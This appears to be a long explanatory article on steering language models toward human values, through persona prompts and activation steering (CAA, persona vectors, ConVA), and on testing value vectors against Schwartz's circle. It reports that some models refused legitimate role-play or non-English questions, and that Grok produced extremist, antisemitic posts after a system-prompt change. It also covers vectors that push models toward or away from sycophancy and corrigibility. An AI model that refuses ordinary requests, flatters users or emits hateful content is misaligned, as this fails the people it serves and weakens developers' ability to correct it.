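For GPT-5.4, the third-person prompt closed about a fifth of the original gap and the persona closed less than a tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by almost the same amount with all three country prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score but gave a usable answer to only 79% of the third-person questions, partly because it often refused in Arabic.

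Some of the third-person advantage may come from the scoring. The study's 21,008 responses work out to one for each combination of question, country, prompt and model, and the researchers compared each single answer with a whole population. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, a model that answers yes is 0.4 away from the population, and one that answers no is 0.6 away. A model that convincingly plays someone from the minority therefore scores worse than one that gives the majority answer. Asking what "someone" would say invites the majority answer. A fairer test of role-play would sample many characters per country and compare the spread of their answers with the real one.

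The gains were also uneven across subjects and countries. All four models did well on religion, and three of them had their best third-person results for Jordan. Results were weak for Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen3-235B's predictions moved away from the real answers. Trust in institutions was also hard to predict. GPT-5.4 overestimated it in India and underestimated it in China. Wedgwood and colleagues think the models have learned rough information about each country that helps them predict large, well-known differences but not subtle ones.

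It is therefore usually better to ask the model for a prediction when simulating a survey. Someone seeking advice, however, gains little from a prediction of somebody else's opinion.

### Stereotypes and unlikely people

A rough picture of a group helps a model guess the average answer, but can mislead it about a member who differs from the average. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested this on models that are now several generations old. They gave each model a persona with a demographic label and an opinion, and had it write statements from that person's point of view. Some personas were "incongruous", pairing a label with an opinion that people with that label are less likely to hold, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion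 or its opposite.

With political personas, statements matched the assigned opinion 92.5% of the time when the opinion fitted the persona's political label and 75.9% when it clashed. The drop was smaller for race and gender, and averaged 9.7 percentage points across the three persona types. In some failures, the model wrote the opinion typical of the group even though the prompt had assigned the opposite one. Such combinations aren't rare in real people. In the American survey data behind the personas, 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

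Liu and colleagues also measured caricature, by checking how far a statement's wording leaned toward the demographic group rather than the topic. Incongruous personas were less caricatured than congruous ones (0.114 against 0.146), but the models were more likely to ignore part of the description. GPT-3.5-turbo stuck to the assigned opinions best of the seven models, but its statements for each persona were also the most alike.

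The same problem could affect values. If a prompt describes a devout grandmother who loves risk and novelty, the model may instead give her the values stereotypical of devout grandmothers, which lie on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle. Liu and colleagues tested opinions on politics, race and gender, so the size of any such effect on Schwartz values is unknown.

Newer models still have trouble playing unlikely people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that HER-32B, one of seven models it examined, sometimes refused a persona on the grounds that its traits were contradictory. One rejected persona was a neurotic, disagreeable accountant, though such people exist. The study also measured how much of the variation in the models' writing, such as vocabulary, hedging and length, came from differences between personas rather than from random sampling. On a scale where higher means more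 from the personas, six of the seven models averaged between 0.22 and 0.41, and only Qwen3-4B passed 0.5. These results suggest that a long list of different personas can produce much less variety than expected, but they don't update the 9.7-point figure, which measures something else.

A role-play prompt can exaggerate the value as well as the character. Han and colleagues warn that explicit value instructions can make answers less natural and more extreme. A prompt that mentions only tradition gives the model no reason to express it in moderation and no information about what else a traditional person cares about. A full value profile supplies some of that information.

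### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The company said an update had brought back outdated instructions, which led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X even when they were extremist.

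The faulty code was live for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes some of the instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to understand the tone and context of a post. These instructions describe a blunt character who fits in with the conversation. Neither requires extremism, but conversations on X sometimes included extremists.

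If xAI's account is right, changing the instructions was enough to alter the values in a deployed model's output within hours, with no retraining. The account doesn't establish which words were responsible, and xAI had an obvious interest in describing the fault as narrow. Several instructions were added together, they interacted with users' posts, and outsiders can't rerun the bot with one line removed at a time. Han and colleagues point to a different instruction, which told Grok to "not shy away from claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

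Even if a change to the prompt led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler", the model still had to be capable of producing such text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that chatbots learn from unfiltered online data and that the changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. A model with different training might only have been rude when given the same prompt.

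### Why people use prompts anyway

The main advantage of prompts, as the Grok episode also shows, is that they are easy to inspect and change. xAI removed the offending code within a day and, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), promised to publish the new system prompt. People can read a published prompt and argue about its wording, even if they can't predict all of its effects. An edit applies from the next reply, and the same model can serve one user who puts tradition first and another who puts achievement first.

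Prompts also work on closed models, and three of the four models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested were closed. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) consider fine-tuning and activation steering generally more effective than prompting, but they study prompting because many users can't use the other two methods.

The steerability index measures how far a system prompt moves a model's answers toward one extreme of a trait, as a fraction of the distance between the two extremes. The prompt lists principles such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work", and the model then says whether it would make other statements about the same trait. If a model already gives the agreeable answer 90% of the time, a prompt for more agreeableness can score at most about 0.1, while a prompt for less could score up to about 0.9.

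Miehling and colleagues found that many models were hard to steer because their default answers already leaned one way, and because they were harder to shift in some directions than others, even where their answers could have moved further. GPT-4o-mini has the first problem with Schwartz values. In Hyland and colleagues' baseline runs, which used no value prompt, it almost always gave the top rating to questionnaire items about equality and justice for all people. A role-play prompt can lower those ratings but can barely raise them.

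## How does activation steering push a model toward a value?

To steer a model's activations toward tradition, an experimenter first needs a value vector, which is a direction in the residual stream associated with expressing tradition. The standard procedure has five steps.

1. Collect contrastive pairs. In one text, a woman turns down a trip so that she can attend her family's yearly dinner. In its partner, she skips the dinner and takes the trip.
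2. Run every text through the model and record the residual stream at each layer, usually averaged over the text's tokens.
3. At each layer, average the activations for the texts that express tradition, do the same for the other texts, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Choose a layer and a steering strength.
5. While the model writes a new answer, multiply the vector by the strength and add it to the residual stream at that layer, for every token.

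The value vector is *v* = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages. Steering replaces each activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α is the strength.

Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. If the tradition texts average (3, 1) and the other texts average (1, 1), the steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). At strength 1.5, an activation of (1, 2) becomes (1, 2) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (4, 2), and the later layers use the changed activation. A strength of −1.5 would give (−2, 2) and push the model away from tradition.

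The second number is zero in the vector because its average is the same in both groups. It might represent the topic of family, which comes up in every text. *SYNC* (2026), which applies the method to personas, explains that it uses matched responses because averaging the differences cancels whatever the two responses share. Anything that differs consistently between the groups stays in the vector, even if it is unrelated to the value. If the tradition texts are also more religious than their partners, the vector will push the model toward religion too.

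### From one pair of words to an automatic pipeline

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the earliest version, *activation addition*, which needed only one pair of prompts. For example, the experimenter subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and adds the resulting vector to the activations for another prompt. With this vector, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, use wedding-related words in over 90% of its texts, compared with about 2% without steering.

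Using one pair of prompts gives a noisy vector and did not work consistently for other behaviours. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final letter, A or B. One letter marks the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other marks the opposite answer. They recorded the activations at that letter and tested vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction from developers).

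In the 13-billion-parameter model, the corrigibility vector at strength 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. A system prompt asking for the behaviour raised it to 0.79, and using both raised it to 0.93. Adding each behaviour's vector to a prompt asking for that behaviour raised the score for five of the seven behaviours and slightly lowered it for sycophancy and refusal.

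CAA did less well against fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the same multiple-choice questions, then had GPT-4 score its free-text answers. The fine-tuned model scored higher than the steered one on five behaviours. Sycophancy was an exception, because fine-tuning taught the model to pick sycophantic options but not to write sycophantic answers. Steering raised the free-text sycophancy score, but only from 0.58 to 1.26 out of 10.

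Someone still had to find or write the multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues automated this work for character traits in 2025 and called the resulting vectors *persona vectors*. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the researcher supplies only a trait's name and description. Another language model then writes system prompts that encourage or suppress the trait. The model being steered answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations under each. The method therefore depends on the model being able to act out the trait when prompted.

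In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this pipeline for ten personality traits, with five pairs of system prompts and forty questions for each trait. They extracted the vectors from half the questions and tested them on the other half, using GPT-4.1-mini to score each trait from 0 to 100.

| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
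| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model already scored so high on dependability that steering could not raise its score. Steering also barely raised its self-interest score, which had plenty of room to increase. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training. If they are right, values such as power, which also put the self first, should be harder to induce than benevolence.

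### How "security" became "digital security"

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) applied steering to Schwartz's ten original values in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. Their method, ConVA, first fixes a problem with the example texts.

When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for sentences for and against security, the two sets covered different topics. Words such as "online", "digital" and "financial" were common in the sentences for security, while "social" and "individual" were common in those against it. Only three of the 25 most frequent words in each set appeared in both. A vector made from these sentences would point partly toward computers and banking, so a model steered with it might recommend a stronger password to someone worried about losing her job.

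Jin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write the sentences in matched pairs. It wrote 100 varied examples for each value, half in the first person and half in the third, including both statements and questions. It then rewrote each example so that the person acted against the value, keeping the situation and grammar as close to the original as possible. For security, the two lists of frequent words now shared 17 words, including "family" and "financial". The words only in the positive list included "safe" and "secure", which do relate to security.

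The instructions also required GPT-4o to justify the person's behaviour in the opposing version instead of implying that it was wrong. Otherwise, the positive texts might present the behaviour as right and the negative texts as wrong, and the vector would represent approval as well as security.

ConVA did better with the matched pairs than with the careless ones across the ten values. But matching doesn't guarantee that the examples cover the whole of a value. When Jin and colleagues checked which tokens each vector made most likely, the achievement vector gave words such as "perseverance", and the hedonism vector gave "indulge" and "treats". The benevolence vector mostly gave forms of "volunteer", which is a narrow version of caring about the people one is close to.

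### The smallest sufficient push

ConVA finds its direction with a linear classifier instead of subtracting averages. For an activation *e*, the classifier estimates the probability that the text expresses the value:

*P*(*e*) = sigmoid(*w* · *e* + *b*), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Training on the matched pairs sets the weights *w* and the number *b*. Moving an activation in the direction of *w* raises the probability fastest, so the value vector is *v* = *w* / ‖*w*‖, which is *w* scaled to length 1.

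The classifier also provides a way to set the strength. The experimenter chooses a target probability *P*₀, and ConVA makes the smallest push that reaches it. To find that push ε, replace *e* with *e* + ε*v* in the classifier, set the result equal to *P*₀ and solve:

ε = [ln(*P*₀ / (1 − *P*₀)) − *w* · *e* − *b*] / ‖*w*‖.

Suppose *w* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, with *b* = −1, *e* = (1, 0) and a target probability of 0.9. Then *w* · *e* = 0.6, so the classifier's input is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and the starting probability is 0.40. The target requires an input of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so the push is 2.2 − (−0.4) = 2.6, and the activation moves to (1, 0) + 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.56, 2.08).

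Other activations need less, as the same classifier shows:

| Activation | Probability before | Push needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.40 | 2.6 |
| (2, 1) | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| (3, 2) | 0.92 | 0 |

CAA would add the same vector to all three. ConVA adjusts the push for each token and layer, and adds nothing where the activation already passes the target. The experimenter still has to choose the target. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the main test model, Jin and colleagues set a separate target for each value, from 0.88 for conformity to 0.975 for security.

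ConVA also has a gate that limits steering to relevant questions. A separate model, trained to detect human values in arguments, scores how strongly the user's question bears on the target value. If the score is below a threshold, ConVA doesn't steer the answer. Steering toward tradition, for example, shouldn't affect the answer to a question about the distance to the Moon.

### ConVA's results

GPT-4o wrote 100 test questions for each value, most of which set the value against something else. One question is whether Sarah should spend her bonus on a luxurious holiday or save it for her child's education. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer leaned toward the target value (control success) and whether it was grammatical (fluency).

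Jin and colleagues report that ConVA improved control success on Llama-2-7b-chat by 29.6% on average, and that at least 97% of answers were fluent for every value. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 50% to 65% of answers would count as 30%. On Llama 3 and five sizes of Qwen2.5 (up to 72 billion parameters), the average gains over the strongest baseline ranged from 13.8% to 41.2%. Power was among the values with lower success for both ConVA and the baselines, which fits the resistance that Feng and colleagues found for self-interest.

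Three people also rated the answers to 100 of the questions without relying on GPT-4o's judgements. The table gives the range across the three raters.

| Method on Llama-2-7b-chat | Answers favouring the value | Fluent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play baseline | 30–43% | 99–100% |
| CAA | 47–52% | 85–86% |
| ConVA | 79–87% | 99–100% |

One of the paper's examples shows CAA's lower fluency. The user asks whether to celebrate traditional holidays even if it means neglecting more personal celebrations, and the CAA answer favours tradition but twice misspells "holidays" as "holays". Weaker steering might have avoided the errors but given less control, so the comparison depends partly on the strength chosen for CAA.

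The role-play baseline is weak. It consists of the line "You have a high level of" followed by the value, a short definition and the question. It includes no instruction to take a side, and Llama 2 tends to answer such questions with a balanced discussion. In the holiday example, the prompted model praised tradition and then recommended a balance. The newer models that Huang and colleagues tested usually picked the action that fitted a named value when told to, although they had only four options. ConVA's lead over this mild prompt is therefore little evidence of how it would compare with a carefully written value instruction.

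The same goes for supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train a model on example answers. It came second to last on Llama-2-7b-chat, averaging 70.3% below ConVA, and Jin and colleagues left it out of their tests on other models, partly because it needed too much memory. But they trained it on a different dataset from ConVA's, though one also organised around Schwartz's values, and they report only one set of training settings. In the CAA experiments, where steering and fine-tuning learned from the same questions, fine-tuning usually did better. ConVA has a clearer advantage in time and hardware. Finding a vector took less than about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card, while fine-tuning for one value took up to 10 hours on a data-centre chip.

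The researchers checked for damage to general ability using four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The unsteered model scored 0.476. With ConVA but no gate, it scored 0.272, barely better than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. The gate brought the score back to 0.455 by switching steering off for most of these questions, so the result doesn't show that a model can reason well while ConVA is steering it. The gate would leave steering on for a hard question that also involves values.

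Jin and colleagues also tested ConVA against contrary prompts. They told the model to play someone who violates the target value, then steered it toward that value. Control success was no lower than without the contrary prompt, and a prompt in favour of the value raised it slightly. The test used a single opposing instruction, which is easier to withstand than a user who keeps arguing over a long conversation.

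GPT-4o wrote the training pairs and the test questions and also judged the answers, which is a further reason for caution. If GPT-4o has a stereotyped idea of tradition, ConVA could learn the stereotype from the training pairs and then score well on questions built around it. The judging looks sound, because GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the human raters on 94% of the answers. But the raters judged answers to the same questions, so their agreement can't rule out the stereotype.

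Neither score measures the quality of the advice. In the holiday example, ConVA's answer counts as both successful and fluent. It calls traditional holidays "a source of joy and connection" and urges the user to honour them, but never mentions the personal celebrations she was worried about neglecting.

### Choosing a layer

Most researchers steer near the middle of the model. Early layers may not yet represent whether a text is about tradition. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the layers. Near the end, information about the text has already shaped the output, which may be why the researchers' steering vectors lost much of their effect around layer 17 of the 7-billion-parameter model.

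They tested every layer at strengths 1 and −1 and kept the one with the largest effect, which was layer 13 for that model. They point out a weakness in this search. Activations, and the vectors taken from them, grow larger from layer to layer, so strength 1 is a different size of push at each layer, and another layer might have had the largest effect at a different strength.

*Persona Matters* (2026) used the same layer for every trait, at about half the model's depth, instead of searching for the best one. It cited earlier work in which middle layers steered best. ConVA steers many layers at once, which Jin and colleagues found more effective than steering one. They include every layer where the classifier is right more than 90% of the time, except the last five. Steering those five made the text less fluent, possibly because the last layers arrange the words.

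### Why too strong a push damages text

Before a model predicts the next token, it rescales its final vector to a standard size, so an extremely strong push makes everything else in the vector negligible. In the two-dimensional example, suppose one prompt produces the activation (1, 2), another produces (1, −3), and the model rescales each to length 1 after steering.

| Strength | First prompt, after rescaling | Second prompt, after rescaling |
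|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.80, −0.60) |
| 100 | (1.00, 0.01) | (1.00, −0.01) |

At strength 1.5, the two prompts still lead to different vectors. At 100, the vectors are almost the same, so the model would write nearly the same thing whatever the user had asked. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that in full-sized transformers, too, the prediction comes to depend only on the steering vector as the strength grows. When they steered models toward joy at strength 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", whether or not those words made sense in context.

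The damage starts well before that point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of words. As the steering strength increases, most words related to the target first become more likely, then less likely as probability concentrates on the few words that best match the vector. Unrelated words peak earlier. This leaves a useful range of intermediate strengths, where the target concept is more likely but the model still has a normal vocabulary to express it. The researchers saw the same rise and fall in real models.

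They also calculated how much steering harms the model's general ability to predict text, measured by cross-entropy, which is higher when predictions are worse. Even a weak push does slight damage. For small pushes, the damage grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength makes it about four times as large.

Steering too strongly can weaken even the target trait. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, scores for the target behaviour typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question dropped throughout. A judge is unlikely to give incoherent text a high score for a personality trait.

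Damage from steering can be hard to see in standard tests. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that scores for knowledge and fluency did not predict when coherence would collapse, and that it collapsed sooner when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. Steering toward a value usually means amplifying a trait, so coherence is likely to collapse sooner. The symptoms also vary with the value. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method lengthened the average answer from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 when steering strongly toward compassion, but did not lengthen answers when steering toward honesty.

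### How researchers choose a strength

Researchers usually try several steering strengths and keep the one that best expresses the target without making the writing worse. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of strengths they used after evaluations by GPT-4 and human readers both showed worse writing at higher strengths. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which steers models toward particular kinds of question, sets a minimum score for fluency and format and treats results below it separately.

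Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength in two steps. The experimenter first finds the largest strength she can use before the output clearly breaks down, for example because a few tokens dominate or the answers stop depending on the prompt. Within that range, she picks the strength that most expresses the target while keeping the loss in quality under a fixed limit. She sets the limit herself, because someone testing whether a vector works at all can accept clumsier text than someone building an advice service.

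A strength that works in one study may not work in another, because its effect depends on the length of the vector. For example, the vector (2, 0) at strength 1.5 moves an activation by 3 units, and so does (1, 0) at strength 3. This is one reason *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) could stop at a strength of 2.5 while Bas and Novak went up to 20.

Bas and Novak found that vectors based on few pairs of examples worked best at low strengths, while those based on more pairs kept improving as the strength rose. Across the 50 behaviours, the distance between the two groups of examples had almost no correlation (−0.045) with how well steering worked. If a vector for tradition steers poorly, collecting more pairs is therefore a better first step than looking for more extreme ones.

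*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) directly limits the damage from steering. It shrinks each steered activation back to its original length, so the push changes only the activation's direction. It also keeps the activation's component along the steering vector within a fixed range, which stops the push from building up over many tokens.

Moderate steering toward values can leave the text close to normal. *VISPA* (2026) presents a system that selects values relevant to a question and steers toward them. Its steered text had a perplexity of 16.05, against 13.98 for unsteered text. Perplexity is higher when text is harder for a model to predict. But no single steering strength suits every prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the text before it, which supports adjusting the strength as the model writes, as ConVA does.

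## Does a steering vector capture one value or a mixture?

A steering vector can raise a model's tradition score but also contain much else, such as a warmer or more formal style that a judge may mistake for the value. The matched examples in ConVA reduce this problem, but the two examples in every pair can still differ in the same unwanted way.

A steering vector that captures a mixture of values is a problem for anyone who wants only one of them. For example, a bank that steers its assistant toward conformity to rules would not want the same vector to make the assistant agree with whatever a customer says.

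### Why successful steering doesn't identify the vector

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the later layers used only the first. The vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) would then change the output in the same way, so we couldn't distinguish them by testing the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for full-sized models. They assume that a small push changes the output in proportion to its strength, so adding a vector *v* at strength α changes the model's next-token scores by about α*Jv*, where the matrix *J* gives how much each score responds to each number in the activation. If some direction *v*₀ has no effect on the scores (*Jv*₀ = 0), then *J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*, so *v* and *v* + *v*₀ steer identically. Large models probably have many such directions.

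Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. They steered two small models toward five traits, such as formality and politeness, and found that adding a random perpendicular direction to the vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They then compared each vector with one from a different method, which finds the direction along which activations vary most. The cosine similarities between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, where 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they are opposite. Yet the trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

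The lowest cosine, −0.54, was between two sentiment vectors. If most perpendicular directions have little effect, the second vector should push sentiment the opposite way from the first. Similar scores therefore suggest that neither vector changed sentiment much, unless the perpendicular part of the second is one of the few directions that have a larger effect.

The proof still implies that many different vectors can get a high score. To learn what a vector contains, researchers have to compare it with vectors for other values, or check what else changes when they use it.

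### Some overlap is normal

Vectors for personality traits overlap in ways that look reasonable. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the vector for agreeableness had cosines of 0.37 with openness, 0.33 with conscientiousness and −0.55 with neuroticism. Such overlaps lead to side effects. When Feng and colleagues steered a model toward nervousness, its carelessness also increased, by 18% as much as its nervousness did.

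The amount of overlap depends partly on the method used to find the directions. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used regression to find directions that predict trait scores from activations, and these directions overlapped little between traits. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* removed the overlap by making all its trait vectors perpendicular, but steering then became much less effective. The paper suggests that the traits may share some structure that the model needs to write coherently.

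Some vectors for human values should therefore overlap too. A vector for tradition, for example, should resemble one for conformity. Schwartz's theory predicts how much each pair of values should have in common, so researchers can test whether the vectors overlap as predicted.

### Testing the vectors against Schwartz's circle

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 26,428 examples covering 20 values: the 19 in Schwartz's refined theory, plus objectivity. Each example contains a question, an answer that expresses the value and an answer that is neutral about it. Almost all the value-expressing answers are arguments that people wrote for the Touché23-ValueEval dataset, while a language model wrote the neutral ones. In a manual check of 100 examples, 89% of the generated answers were valid.

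The researchers made one vector per value from a sample of 200 examples, keeping a tenth for testing. They then subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one and calculated the cosine between each of the 190 pairs of vectors.

If twenty values are spaced evenly around a circle, adjacent values are 360 / 20 = 18 degrees apart. The theory predicts that two values *k* steps apart have a similarity of cos(18° × *k*).

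| Steps apart | Angle | Predicted similarity | Example, starting from tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18° | 0.95 | Conformity to rules |
| 5 | 90° | 0 | Caring (benevolence) |
| 6 | 108° | −0.31 | Achievement |
| 10 | 180° | −1 | Self-direction of thought |

A rank correlation between the predicted and actual similarities measures how well the vectors match the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues compared seven steering methods. Four, including CAA, get their direction from the activations of the example texts. The other three search for any shift that makes the model give the desired answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The last column gives the percentage-point increase in how often the base model chose the value-expressing answer over the neutral one.

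| Method | Source of the direction | Match with circle, base model | Match after instruction tuning | Gain on target value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activations, split into more specific features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| CAA | Average difference in activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | CAA direction, applied as a rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | Classifier of activations, followed in small steps | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
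| BiPO | Preferences between answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | Probabilities of the desired answers | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | Estimated effect of one training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| No steering | Activations for value-expressing answers | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |

OPT steered about as well as SAS on this model, but its vectors hardly followed the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that methods optimised on outputs can find shortcuts that produce the right answers without using the model's own representation of the value. The two groups also differed on another theory, which sorts six moral concerns into two families.

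However, the two groups steer equally well only on Qwen. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer gained 17.6 to 19.9 points, while the three output-optimised methods gained 6.0 to 7.5. A method that found its target poorly on Llama would probably match the circle poorly too.

Even the best match, from SAS, is loose. Its ordinary correlation is also 0.51, which squares to 0.26, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in similarity. The reported *p*-value is below 10⁻¹³, but the standard test treats the 190 similarities as independent when they all come from the same 20 vectors. The unsteered score of 0.22 is a more useful comparison. The paper is also inconsistent about CAA on Llama 3.1 8B, giving its match as 0.50 in one place and 0.37 in another.

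Larger models matched better within each family. The score for CAA rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one. Instruction tuning lowered the match for every method, and roughly halved it for CAA. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this on only one pair of models, so the usual size of the effect is unknown. The effect matters because nearly all the models that people ask for advice are instruction-tuned.

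### What happens to the other values?

The same study steered a model toward each value in turn and tested it on all the others. If the model's behaviour follows the circle of values, steering toward tradition should help most with conformity and least with self-direction.

Some vectors are stronger than others, and some values are easier to raise. The researchers therefore subtracted each vector's average effect and each tested value's average gain. They averaged what remained at each distance around the circle and scored how steadily it fell from neighbouring values to opposite ones, with 1 meaning a perfectly steady fall. On Qwen, the four activation-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 and the output-optimised ones 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama, the activation-based methods scored 0.43 to 0.99 and the output-optimised ones scored below zero.

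Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but the adjusted numbers can't show suppression. Suppose steering toward tradition raises conformity by 12 points, achievement by 8 and self-direction by 4. Subtracting the average of 8 leaves 4, 0 and −4, so self-direction appears to fall although it rose. The pattern shows that a tradition vector affects related values more than unrelated ones, but not whether it also raises all values, as it would if it carried a general tendency toward value-laden answers.

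The researchers also argue that a vector's match with the circle predicts these side effects better than its success on the target value does. The match had a correlation of 0.84 with their main measure of side effects, compared with 0.78 for success on the target value. That difference is too small to rely on with only 14 combinations of method and model, although it was larger on a second measure.

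### Does matching the circle mean capturing the value?

The match could come from the training examples. Abootorabi and colleagues made about 2.7 examples from each argument in the Touché dataset, so one argument can help build the vectors for several values. *Value Portrait* (2025) found that when a text strongly engages two values in the same direction, those values tend to be close together on Schwartz's circle. Vectors for tradition and conformity might therefore resemble each other simply because they share source material.

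Abootorabi and colleagues checked this with a sample in which about half the examples had only one value label. The match for CAA fell from 0.46 to 0.32 on Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 on Llama. The score for unsteered activations also fell, so the drop may partly reflect a different mix of examples. Examples shared between values probably explain some of the match but not all of it, though the other half of the sample could still have had several labels. Rewording every question and answer made little difference to CAA, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on particular words.

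The circle also appears when no model is being steered or answering questions. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) ran each of the 57 sentences of the Portrait Values Questionnaire through an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. They subtracted the average of all 57 vectors from each one and measured how similar the values were to one another. Across 171 pairs of values, these similarities correlated at 0.74 with the correlations between the same values in human answers from 49 countries.

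The wording of the questionnaire is therefore enough to recover much of the circle. A sentence about keeping customs resembles a sentence about obeying rules, and neither resembles one about forming independent opinions. The embedding models may have seen the questionnaire and Schwartz's theory in training, though Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much. Steering vectors made from texts could acquire the same arrangement from the way people write about values, even if the vectors don't affect how a model weighs one value against another.

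A good match with the circle is still reasonable evidence that the vectors reflect the meaning of value language. People probably write about customs and obedience in similar ways partly because the same people tend to care about both. We wouldn't expect vectors that captured only tone or length to form a circle. Han and colleagues also recover the circle from directions shared by prompted and unprompted value expression.

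This is weaker evidence about how steering affects advice. In the holiday question, a tradition vector has to make the model give the family custom more weight against a promotion. Neither the cosines nor a choice between a value-laden argument and a neutral one tests that. A poor match doesn't prove that a vector fails either, since OPT matched poorly and still raised its targets by almost ten points on Qwen.

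### Twenty-one workplace values in almost one direction

Subtracting the average vector hides anything that all the vectors share. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) measured overlap without that step, and the result looks very different.

In one study, researchers wanted models to follow an organisation's code of conduct, using 21 workplace values such as integrity, confidentiality and innovation. The values come from PROTECT, a dataset of workplace scenarios, each labelled with the values it involves. For each training scenario, a model wrote one response that followed all the relevant values and another that violated them. The steering vector for confidentiality was the average difference in activations between the two responses across the scenarios labelled with confidentiality. The vectors for the other values were computed in the same way.

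The average cosine between two of these vectors was 0.94 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.91 for Mistral-7B and 0.94 for Phi-3.5-mini. A cosine that high leaves little room for anything specific to one value. If two vectors have length 1 and cosine *c*, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other has length √(1 − *c*²). For *c* = 0.93, that is

√(1 − 0.93²) = √0.135 ≈ 0.37.

Only 37% of the vector's length lies in a distinct direction. Mittal and colleagues calculated the effective number of directions among the 21 vectors, which would be 21 if they were all perpendicular and 1 if they all pointed the same way. It was between 1.1 and 1.2 for each model.

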